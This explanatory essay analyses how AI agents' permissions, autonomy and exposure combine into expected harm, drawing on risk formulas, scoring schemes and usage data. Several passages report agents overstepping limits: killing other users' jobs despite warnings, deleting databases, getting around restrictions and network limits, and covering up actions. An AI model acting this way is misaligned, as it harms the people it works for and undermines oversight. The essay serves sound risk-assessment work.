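# How permissions and autonomy change the harm one AI action can do

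## Risk as rate times exposure times severity

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on outside systems, often over many steps. These tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a web browser, a command line, a payment service or a company's customer records. An agent with a payment tool can move money itself, whereas a chatbot without tools produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting such systems, describes this as AI risk moving from information to operations, because an agent couples a model's output to its execution.

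What an agent can do in practice depends on its permissions and its autonomy. A permission is access that a person or organisation grants the agent, such as a credential, a spending limit or the right to delete files. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without a person reviewing its steps. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of agents, grades autonomy from 1 to 5. At level 1 a person approves every action, at level 3 a person reads the logs once a day, and at level 5 nobody reviews individual actions.

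### The claim

Developers have had some success, by their own measurements, in making their models misbehave less often. Several authors argue that total harm can still rise, because people use better agents more and trust them with more consequential work.

Anthropic made the argument in April 2026 in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (a system card describes a model's tests and risks). The company judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning roughly that its behaviour came closest to what the company intends, but also judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared this to mountaineering. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the added danger can outweigh the added care. A more capable model can likewise do more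 damage when it goes wrong. It may also choose methods that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, and because it is more useful, people have a reason to give it more permissions and watch it less.

Anthropic based this on use by its own staff, who gave early versions of the model wider access than its predecessors and checked on it less often. They recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and the model took down all the similar jobs that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic reports that reckless actions were rarer than with earlier models but tended to have more dramatic consequences. A few dozen cases at one company show that this pattern can occur, but they are too few to estimate the average harm per incident, and Anthropic did not try to.

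Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the model, rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". That rating covers only the danger that a model uses its access inside an organisation to make some later major harm more likely, and excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low" in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, so the new rating does not by itself show that harm per failure had grown.

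*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents gathered from public sources, applies the same argument to future harm. It argues that severity depends on both how prone models are to misbehave and what tasks and resources people entrust to them. It forecasts that the same propensities will do substantially more harm if agents gain access to critical infrastructure and larger sums of money.

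### Three factors, one unit

The *misbehaviour rate* is the share of an agent's actions that are harmful or unauthorised, whether by error or by intent. An action is one tool call or command that reads or changes something outside the model. The definition leaves out motive because the owner of a deleted database suffers the same loss whatever the agent's motive, and because motive can be unclear. Misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences could explain the worst cases in *Scheming in the wild*, which include database deletions and an infrastructure outage, at least as well as a hidden aim could.

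*Exposure* is the number of actions in which misbehaviour could occur. *Severity* is the harm from one misbehaviour after any detection and repair, so it depends on how much a single action can affect and how much of the damage someone can undo. *Expected harm* is the probability-weighted average of total harm over a period, such as a year.

Other papers break risk into different factors. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure becomes a harm once safeguards have acted, and the expected severity of that harm. The last two factors together make up severity as defined here. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by economists at the US Federal Reserve, adapts the formula that banks use for credit losses. It multiplies the probability of a harmful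 action by its severity and its "blast radius", the engineers' term for how much one action can affect. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) multiplies only the probability of a violation by its expected severity. The last two formulas leave out how often people use the agent. If an organisation doubles its use of an agent, its expected harm doubles, even if the result of either formula stays the same.

All these formulas measure harm that starts with something going wrong. Srivastava points out that harm also arises when a system does exactly what its designers intended or when a person misuses it, and counts those losses separately.

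Multiplying rate by exposure works only when both use the same unit, so a rate per action goes with a number of actions. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 action in 1,000 and a typical task takes 50 actions. If the misbehaviours are independent, about 4.9% of tasks contain at least one. Multiplying the rate per action by the number of *tasks* would understate the number of misbehaviours fiftyfold. At 500 actions per task, the understatement is 500-fold and about 39% of tasks are affected, although the agent is no worse at any single step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this effect in practice, finding that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions.

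Published rates come in many units. In the Mythos Preview system card alone, attempts to get around restrictions appeared in under 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). Clear cover-ups by earlier versions appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Attempts to get past network restrictions appeared in about 0.05% of training episodes. These rates cannot be combined or ranked until someone converts them to a common unit. Srivastava's rule is to choose one exposure unit and state the denominator of every rate.

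### Why averages can give the wrong total

Actions differ in kind: reading a file carries little risk, and wiring a payment carries more. For each kind *i*, let *n* be the number of actions in the period, *p* the misbehaviour rate and *s* the average severity of a misbehaviour of that kind. Then

expected harm = n₁p₁s₁ + n₂p₂s₂ + … = Σ nᵢpᵢsᵢ

The sum of expected harms is still correct when misbehaviours come in clusters, because averages add whether or not the events are independent. Clustering does change how bad the worst year is.

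A developer usually publishes one overall rate, and it is tempting to multiply that by total use and by a typical severity. With *N* for the total number of actions, and with every average weighted by how many actions of each kind there are, the exact relation is

expected harm = N × (average rate × average severity + covariance of rate and severity)

The product of average rate, average exposure and average severity equals the true risk only when rate and severity are uncorrelated across kinds of action. The product is too low if agents go wrong more often in dangerous kinds of action, and too high if they go wrong less often there.

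An invented example shows how large the error can be. A misbehaviour costs $1 in a low-stakes action and $100,000 in a high-stakes one. From the first period to the second, the developer makes the agent ten times more reliable at low-stakes work, and its owner assigns it ten times as many high-stakes actions.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes actions | 999,000 | 999,000 |
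| Low-stakes misbehaviour rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| High-stakes actions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| High-stakes misbehaviour rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected misbehaviours | 1,000 | about 110 |
| Average rate | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 9,200 |
| Expected harm | about $101,000 | about $1,000,000 |

The average rate falls about ninefold, but expected harm rises about tenfold. Ten of the 110 misbehaviours account for nearly all of the higher harm total.

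In the first period both kinds of action misbehave at the same rate, so multiplying the averages (a million actions, a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a severity of $101) gives the correct harm. In the second period the average severity across all actions is about $992 and the product is roughly $109,000, so an analyst working from averages would wrongly conclude that harm had barely changed. Averaging severity over the misbehaviours alone gives the correct product, with an average of $101 in the first period and about $9,100 in the second. But this average already depends on the rates, and nobody can observe it until the misbehaviours have happened.

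In this example, the mix of actions changed, but no single kind of action became more harmful. "Rising severity" can therefore mean that the same action now does more damage or that agents take more of the damaging actions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) model how this risk changes over time. Let ε be the share of test tasks in which a model misbehaves, and suppose the harm of each instance grows by a factor *r* every year. Expected harm per task after *t* years is then ε × rᵗ. Fogelson and colleagues assume this growth for illustration, because more capable models can do bigger harms, and do not estimate *r*. The rate stays between 0 and 100%, but the harm has no upper limit. If the rate halves each year, harm per task still grows whenever *r* is above 2. If use also doubles each year, total harm grows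 whenever *r* is above 1.

### What the argument rests on

The arithmetic shows only that harm *can* rise while misbehaviour becomes rarer. Whether harm is rising depends first on whether severity is rising, in either sense. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think the upper bound of severity appears to be rising, in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents whose authors include several insurers. They accept that alignment and accuracy have improved, but find that capability is improving faster than reliability, and they contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025. This is weak support for a claim about permissions, because *The Law of Stop* classes the wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT as harm from information, where no agent acted on anything. The worst case on record also tends to get worse as use grows, even if the underlying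 severity doesn't change, because there are more cases.

The other open question is whether an average captures the harm. In the first period of the example, the expected number of high-stakes misbehaviours is one. If they are independent, more than a third of such periods would have none, and the harm would be about $1,000 instead of the expected $101,000. An organisation that saw only one of those periods would think its agent very safe. The problem is worse if harm is heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events dominate the total, and a falling number of incidents per use would not show whether it is.

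### The optimistic reading

The example assumes that the agent improves only where little is at stake. Developers have good reason to reduce the more serious failures too, and some evidence suggests that they do. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI counted roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. OpenAI also reports that, in tests with hard or impossible tasks, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%.

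If the high-stakes failure rate in the example had also fallen tenfold, expected harm would have stayed at about $100,000 despite the extra use. If the rate had halved, as it did in OpenAI's simulation, expected harm would have been about $500,000. To keep high-stakes harm level, the failure rate has to fall by the same factor as the number of high-stakes actions grows. OpenAI invites users in its launch post to delegate "with greater confidence", so the lower rate and the wider use may well arrive together.

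Very low rates are also hard to prove. By the standard bound that Srivastava uses, 299 trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, a rate below 1 in 100, and 2,995 show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000, which would keep harm constant in the example, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, all resembling real use. Progress has also been uneven. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour and was still sometimes reckless. Anthropic later found that the recklessness in its cybersecurity incidents was more serious than any described in its earlier system cards.

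The optimist also points out that people can limit exposure, because they decide what an agent may do and can wait before allowing more. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, recommends increasing autonomy only when controls become stronger, and lists access broader than the task requires as a risk. If the owner in the example had kept the agent to 1,000 high-stakes actions until its record on them improved, expected harm would have fallen slightly. Developers have sometimes limited exposure in this way. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and urged its outside users not to deploy it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after the model misbehaved, then restored limited access once it had built new tests and monitoring.

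In both cases, though, the tests before deployment had missed the most important failures, and the companies found them by letting staff use the models. An agent's record can justify giving it access, but part of that record exists only after someone has granted the access.

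## What makes one wrong action more or less harmful

An agent's owner can estimate how much harm one wrong action could do before the agent has a track record, because much of that harm depends on the agent's permissions and the people who might repair the damage, rather than on the model.

The credit-loss formula that Nagaraj and Lee adapted breaks this estimate into parts. A bank estimates the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt that the bank would fail to recover, and the amount the borrower would owe at the time. The version for agents has three matching factors:

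expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity given harm × reach

severity given harm = magnitude × (1 − recoverability)

recoverability = chance of detection in time × chance of repair once detected

*Reach* is how much a wrong action affects, counted in records, accounts, systems or dollars. *Magnitude* is the harm before any repair. Severity, as defined earlier, is therefore magnitude × reach × (1 − recoverability).

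Magnitude has to mean harm *per unit reached*, or the formula counts scale twice. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a million customer records, and permanently losing each one would cost $2. The possible loss is $2 million, but entering that total as the magnitude and multiplying by a million records gives $2 trillion. Nagaraj and Lee don't specify a unit, but in their simulation they treat reach as a multiplier that equals 1 in normal operation, which also avoids counting scale twice.

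Suppose someone notices such a deletion in time in 90% of cases and can restore the data in 80% of those. Recoverability is then 72%, and the average loss is 28% of $2 million, or $560,000. If the chance of noticing in time drops to 50%, recoverability drops to 40% and the average loss rises to $1.2 million, even though the agent has done the same thing.

The product is an approximation because harm often doesn't grow in proportion to reach. Shutting down one of two redundant servers may harm nobody, while shutting down both takes the service offline.

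### Reach and recoverability

An agent's usual behaviour is a poor guide to what it can access. An agent that has only ever edited one folder may hold a credential that covers the whole disk. Banks have a similar problem with unused credit lines, because a borrower in trouble tends to draw on them before defaulting, so banks count part of the unused credit when they estimate how much they could lose. Nagaraj and Lee propose a similar adjustment for permissions that an agent holds but rarely uses, and for routes by which it could gain more access than anyone intended.

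OWASP, a software security non-profit, describes a user asking an agent to clear a cache in its draft scoring system for agents. The agent takes this as an instruction to delete the root directory, which contains everything on the machine. The commands are valid and the agent has permission to run them. If it had only had permission to change the cache folder, the same misreading would have done almost no harm.

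Recovering from a harmful action requires both noticing the harm and repairing it. A deletion that a backup could reverse does as much harm as a permanent one if nobody notices until the backup has expired. Recovery can also be partial, as when a backup holds all but the last day's work. An action is *irreversible* when nobody can repair the harm, however soon they notice it. Nagaraj and Lee give the examples of an irrevocable payment to an outside party and a dataset that has already left the organisation. Their theorem that only prevention works against irreversible harm starts from the fact that detection and repair can't help in such cases.

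Reach and recoverability can also depend on each other. If an agent's credential covers both the live data and the backups, one mistaken command can destroy both. An attacker who tries to hide can worsen all the factors at once. In either case, multiplying the factors' separate averages underestimates the average harm.

### Why autonomy enters twice

Nagaraj and Lee measure autonomy by the number of steps, *T*, that an agent takes between human checkpoints. If each step has the same independent chance *h* of being harmful, the calculation behind the earlier figures for tasks of 50 and 500 actions gives the chance that a run contains at least one harmful step:

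1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With *h* = 0.001, this is 1.2% for 12 steps, 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000 steps.

Doubling the number of steps in a run at most doubles the chance of at least one harmful step. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, if the chance for *T* steps is *p*, the chance for 2*T* steps is 2*p* − *p*², which is never more than 2*p*. This contradicts their statement that the chance grows faster than linearly when *h* is small. Growth is almost proportional while *p* is small and then slows down, because a second harmful step in the same run adds nothing to the chance of at least one.

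A second harmful step adds more harm, and about 26% of 1,000-step runs contain two or more. The expected number of harmful steps is *hT*, the misbehaviour rate times the exposure. It grows in proportion to the length of the run and is the better factor for estimating total harm.

Doing the same amount of work in fewer, longer runs does not change the average number of harmful steps, provided that *h* stays constant. An agent that takes 1,000 steps makes one harmful step on average, whether it works in ten runs of 100 or a single run of 1,000, although the long run is much more likely to include a harmful step than any one of the short runs.

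Autonomy also affects whether damage can be undone, because a later review leaves more time for it to become permanent. Suppose a system keeps deleted files for the next 200 steps of an agent's work, and a reviewer at the end of each run catches every wrong deletion. With runs of 100 steps, the reviewer can restore every file. If a run lasts 1,000 steps, the reviewer can restore only the files deleted in the last 200, which is about 20% of the wrong deletions if they are spread evenly. The average loss per wrong deletion therefore rises from nothing to about 80% of the file's value.

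Harm can grow faster than the length of a run because mistakes become harder to undo as the run continues. A reviewer also has more to read after a long run and may miss more.

Approval before an action, unlike review afterwards, lets a person who spots a wrong action stop it from happening, so it lowers the misbehaviour rate and helps even where nobody could undo the result. Level 2 of the autonomy scale in *Recursive Governance* falls in between, because a person may intervene but the action goes ahead after a time limit. If nobody looks before then, this offers no more protection than having no approval.

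### Capability, autonomy and potential harm

A more capable model does not necessarily do more harm per mistake. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose rules for who may use which AI systems, rating capability, autonomy and the stakes of the field of use on separate scales. They argue that two equally capable systems can carry very different risks if one acts more independently, and that the same capability has different worst cases in different fields. For example, a model's mistakes are much more severe when it makes irrevocable payments than when it drafts internal memos.

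Capability still matters indirectly. A more capable agent may extend its reach by finding a way around a restriction, and the hard-to-follow methods that Anthropic described make detection less likely. A more capable agent may also be better at noticing and repairing its own mistakes, so the net effect could be more or less severe harm.

Whoever builds or deploys an agent partly decides how autonomous it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to act without the user, and describes five roles the user can have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. By this definition, a company can run a very capable model at low autonomy.

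Some autonomy scales mix an agent's abilities with its freedom to act without approval. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels that rise with memory, planning and the ability to learn from past failures. The top level also includes alignment with human values. An agent that planned and reflected well would rank high on this scale even if a person approved everything it did. The scale suits the survey's purpose, which is to catalogue the security weaknesses that each ability brings, but it is a poor guide to how severe a wrong action would be.

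*Potential harm* is the most harm a permission allows if everything goes wrong and nobody repairs anything. *Realised harm* is the harm a particular incident causes. If an agent that may pay up to $1 million overpays an invoice by $40, the potential harm is $1 million and the realised harm is $40. Severity is the average realised harm across the misbehaviours that happen, so it lies between zero and the potential harm.

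Giving an AI agent broader permissions immediately increases the harm it could do. It increases the severity of actual harm only if some wrong actions use the wider access or if the change makes harm harder to undo. Evidence that agents are getting broader permissions therefore suggests that potential harm is rising, but we need data on actual losses to show that severity has risen too.

### Four hard cases

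The table applies the definitions to four wrong actions. All the figures are invented.

| Wrong action | Reach | Magnitude per unit | Potential harm | Recoverability | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes customer records that have a tested backup | 1,000,000 records | $2 | $2,000,000 | 98% | $40,000 |
| Emails a confidential bid to a competitor | 1 message | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | $50,000 |
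| Posts a database password on a public page | 1,000,000 records | $2 | $2,000,000 | 90% | $200,000 |
| Sends one customer record to the wrong server | 1 record | $2 | $2 | 0% | $2 |

**A large deletion that someone can undo.** The deletion affects a million records but has a lower severity than the single email. The $40,000 is an average over many cases in which the company loses no data and a few in which it loses all of it. That figure leaves out the cost of the interruption. If customers can't use the service for six hours while staff restore the records, at $10,000 an hour, the company loses another $60,000, which no backup can recover. The data loss and the interruption are separate harms, and each needs its own estimate of recoverability.

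A single email that reveals a bid can do a lot of harm, because the harm comes from its content and the recipient will have read it before anyone can act. An agent's owner might rate sending email as a minor permission because one message reaches one person, but limiting the number of emails the agent may send would not prevent this harm.

**A read-only agent that leaks a secret.** The third action needs only read permission, because the agent can leak the secret through its output, such as a reply, a log or a web page. If the secret is a password, the reach includes everything the password opens. Recoverability is 90% on the assumption that staff usually replace the password before anyone uses it. If the agent had leaked patients' medical histories instead, recoverability would be close to zero because they can't be replaced.

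The last action leaks one record and costs $2. An agent that repeats it once a second leaks 86,400 records a day, which costs $172,800. If nobody notices for 30 days, the total is about $5.2 million, the largest in this set. Detection may well be slow, because each action is too small to set off an alarm and an owner looking at single actions would ignore it.

An analyst can count the leak as 2.6 million misbehaviours of $2 each, or as one misbehaviour, such as a wrong address in a configuration file, whose reach grows until someone stops it. Both give the same total, but using the count as the exposure and the total as the severity counts the leak twice. If one company logs each leaked record and another logs each faulty configuration, the second will report far fewer incidents and a far higher severity per incident for the same harm.

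The leak also shows a weakness in the formula for recoverability, which treats detection as either in time or too late. When harm repeats, the total depends on how long detection takes. Finding the leak on day 1 prevents the other 29 days of harm but doesn't recover the records already leaked.

### What risk scores leave out

Organisations that run many agents need a quick way to decide which ones deserve the most scrutiny, and several authors have proposed scoring schemes. The score in *Recursive Governance*, which Nagaraj also co-wrote, is

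score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact is scored from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest potential harm from a wrong output, and autonomy is the agent's level on the scheme's five-point scale. Each tool adds points by type, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers, up to a total of 20. A score of 28.5 or more puts the agent in the highest-risk tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lowest.

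The limit on tool points stops an agent from ranking high just because it has many harmless tools. One of the scheme's test cases, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier. Simply adding up the tool points would have placed it near the top.

The scheme gives autonomy so much weight that any agent at autonomy level 1 lands in the lowest tier whatever its permissions, because the most it can score is 14. An agent with an impact of 9 and a single wire-transfer tool scores 7.4, less than the indexer, if a person approves every action (autonomy 1). If nobody reviews its actions (autonomy 5), it scores 29 and moves to the highest tier. The scheme therefore relies on people taking their approvals seriously. It also counts autonomy twice, because the description of an impact of 10 already includes the absence of human confirmation.

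*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) avoids that weakness. It rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, blast radius, reversibility, data sensitivity, and the paths through which data can leave. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest-risk tier, so low ratings on other dimensions can't offset it. The document indexer would be in this tier if it read regulated data, which fits the read-only leak better.

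The drawback is a very crowded top tier. Long-term memory alone earns a 3, so an agent that merely remembers its earlier conversations ranks as high as one with full authority over transactions. Liu and colleagues also average the ratings across the dimensions to separate medium from low risk, but under their published rules the average never changes the outcome. It can exceed 1 only if at least one rating is a 2 or a 3, and that rating already lifts the agent out of the lowest tier.

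*Recursive Governance* and Liu and colleagues score whole agents, but severity is a property of individual actions. An agent that reads a thousand files and sends one payment gets a single score for both. *AURA* (2025), another scoring framework, comes closer to measuring severity because it rates each action in its context, but it then combines the ratings into a single number using weights that someone has to choose.

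The numbers in these schemes are rankings, so arithmetic on them can mislead. An impact of 10 is worse than an impact of 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Multiplying impact by autonomy gives the same score to an agent with an impact of 10 that needs approval for everything and an agent with an impact of 2 that nobody reviews. OWASP includes a caveat about this kind of scale in its own scoring system.

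The scores also leave out how often the agent misbehaves and how much people use it, so they can't give expected harm. A reversibility rating doesn't account for the chance that someone will notice the action in time to undo it. *Recursive Governance* tests its score on 17 invented agents, and Liu and colleagues illustrate theirs with an example, so neither shows that agents with higher scores cause larger losses. The scores can help an organisation decide where to look first, but a rise in the average score would not show that harm per failure had grown.

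### Why harms resist a single unit

The invented cases were easy to compare because every harm was measured in dollars. Real agents cause harms of different kinds. Nagaraj and Lee list injury, loss of privacy and wrong prioritisation for an agent that sorts patients by urgency, and outages, lost data and weaker security for coding agents. They argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between one exposed customer record, one dollar and one breach of the rules, and that fixing a rate hides a value judgement inside a constant.

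Which of two incidents counts as more harmful can depend on the dollar value assigned to each exposed record. Suppose one incident costs $1 million and exposes 1,000 records, while another costs $500,000 and exposes 50,000. The second is worse only if each exposed record counts as more than about $10 of harm.

People do set such rates. Courts award damages for injuries, and insurers price them in advance. A company that divides one safety budget between different risks also sets a rate, even if it never writes it down. A bank can make up a loan loss with other money, which is why reserves work for banks. But a patient who receives compensation is still injured, so counting the payment as recovery would understate the harm.

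Adding up all harms in dollars also lets a large enough saving justify any injury. Nagaraj and Lee therefore keep a separate limit for each kind of harm, with finance, security and compliance staff each responsible for their own, and allow some limits that no saving can justify exceeding. This makes it harder to say which of two agents is riskier overall. Without a way to convert one kind of harm into another, an agent is clearly riskier only if it does at least as much harm of every kind and more of at least one.

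Financial losses per incident could rise while injuries per incident fall. Whether severity had increased overall would then depend on how injuries are weighed against money, so a claim that severity is rising can be tested only if the kind of harm is specified.

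## Whether agents are being given more consequential access

Whether one action can now do more harm depends on what a typical agent can change, how much is at stake when it does, and whether a person checks first. Growth in the number of agents does not show an increase in harm per action, because agents that can only read files can't delete them, however many there are. Most of the relevant evidence comes from software development, where people first used agents on a large scale.

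### From reading to acting

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and did the research in collaboration with the Bank of England. The tools all use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software, released in November 2024. Developers publish small programs called *servers*, each of which bundles the tools for one system, such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet.

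An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. *Perception* tools read data, *reasoning* tools analyse it, and *action* tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. To check the model's classifications, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 items, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

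Stein estimated use by counting downloads of the servers from the main online libraries of JavaScript and Python software. Download figures existed for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Action tools made up 27% of these downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

General-purpose tools drove most of this shift. The first action tools to gain ground each worked with one application. Later, people increasingly downloaded tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer, and general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of all downloads. About 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could take actions. Nearly all perception tools were narrow, typically fetching data from one service.

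A tool that can only send cryptocurrency from one wallet can lose at most what the wallet holds. A tool that controls a browser, however, can do whatever the browser's logged-in accounts allow, so the person who installs it may not know how much it could affect. Stein adds that such tools are harder to govern, because the same tool can download a file the user needs or a piece of malware, and checking every use takes a lot of work.

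### How far to trust the figure of 65%

A download installs a tool, which the agent may then call thousands of times or never. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out. The method also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers one tool for reading files and four for changing them, a single download adds four uses of action tools to the count, even if the agent only reads. The share of agents' calls that change something could therefore be well below 65%.

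The size of the rise is uncertain too. Thirteen servers account for 79% of the downloads from the JavaScript library, so one popular browser tool, or one mistake in classifying it, can change the total. The series also begins in the month the standard came out, when there were few servers to download. Developers may have published and tried the reading tools first, in which case part of the rise reflects a new standard maturing and is little evidence about agents in general.

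The sample also leaves out the private tools that companies build for their own agents. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. A company's internal tools may well reach more valuable systems than any tools it would publish. The omission affects the level more than the trend, though nobody knows whether private tools have shifted towards taking actions at the same pace.

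### What is at stake

Stein judged how consequential the tools are using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET includes scores from 0 to 100 based on a survey of workers about how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and money. Stein matched each tool to an occupation and classed the tool as high-stakes if the occupation scored above 75 and medium-stakes if it scored between 50 and 75.

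Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Servers for software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads. Some high-stakes tools managed medication, filed taxes or navigated drones, but tools in high-stakes occupations usually handled the less serious parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, processed images rather than authorising prescriptions. Stein concluded that agents had expanded only a little into higher-stakes work, mainly in finance. This is the best evidence that people have not yet handed agents dangerous work on a large scale.

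An occupation's score only roughly indicates what a tool can damage, though. A tool that edits files gets the same score whether the files are rough drafts or the settings of a live service. Agents with ordinary coding tools have deleted live databases. The score can also overstate the stakes, as it does for a tool that only processes images in a high-stakes medical job.

Finance stands out because its high-stakes occupations have more action tools than their scores would predict. Stein counted 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period. Agents therefore have many more ways to pay, but the count doesn't show that payments make up a larger share of what they can do.

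Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is a better source on changes in the work itself. The company had a model classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Sessions spent mainly on operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% of the total, while sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. New code usually has to pass tests and review before it can affect a customer, but a wrong setting on a live system can cause harm immediately. Monitoring may change nothing, though, so not all of the increase involves riskier actions.

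Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average rose by 27% over the period, and by 34% for operating software. The estimates are coarse, and the company uses them mainly to compare tasks. They also measure the value of success, which can differ greatly from the harm caused by failure. A failed attempt to build an expensive internal report may only waste time, whereas a mistake in a five-minute firewall change can take a business offline.

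### How often people check

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the most detailed published data on how people supervise agents. The company studied Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions, and about a million tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build on its models. The API covers a much wider range of uses, but Anthropic could see each call only in isolation. For privacy reasons, staff could not inspect the data, so Claude classified it.

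At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

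Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. It also acknowledges that these users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Either way, an interruption may come too late to stop an action that takes effect immediately, such as a payment.

This comparison is between new and experienced users, so it does not show that the average user became more permissive over time. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Among all users, the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the added autonomy was in a few long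 runs, where mistakes have more time to become permanent.

On the public API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

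The 0.8% figure is reassuring about a typical call but much less so about a typical task, because an agent that makes 124 harmless calls and then one irrevocable payment also has an irreversible share of 0.8%. In a sample of a million calls, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Most of them probably harmed nobody, since they include emails to customers, most of which are fine. The figure is also a single measurement from early 2026, so it can't show whether irreversible actions are becoming more common.

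These classifications contain known errors. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The company also can't always tell real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security evaluations. Claude's risk scores are hard to interpret as potential losses. On a scale from 1 to 10, autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4.

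Anthropic sells these agents, and in the same publication it argued against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Outsiders can't check its private data. The results are still useful, partly because some are awkward for the company, such as the finding that humans are less involved in complex tasks.

### What an approval is worth

Six months later, the company published figures that cast doubt on how much protection approvals had been giving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents. Most individual requests are for routine commands, which partly explains the high approval rate, but Anthropic believes many users click without reading.

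It also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users may do better, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a separate study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. It found that people adjust their supervision to the task's risk and importance, and to trust and time pressure. If they pay more attention when more is at stake, the overall approval rate understates how carefully they check dangerous actions.

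Users were also widening the agent's permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python's, which is practically the same thing. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests turned off. Of these sources, this one comes closest to measuring permissions directly, and it shows them getting broader. But Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing manual approval, so it had a reason to choose ones that made manual approval look weak.

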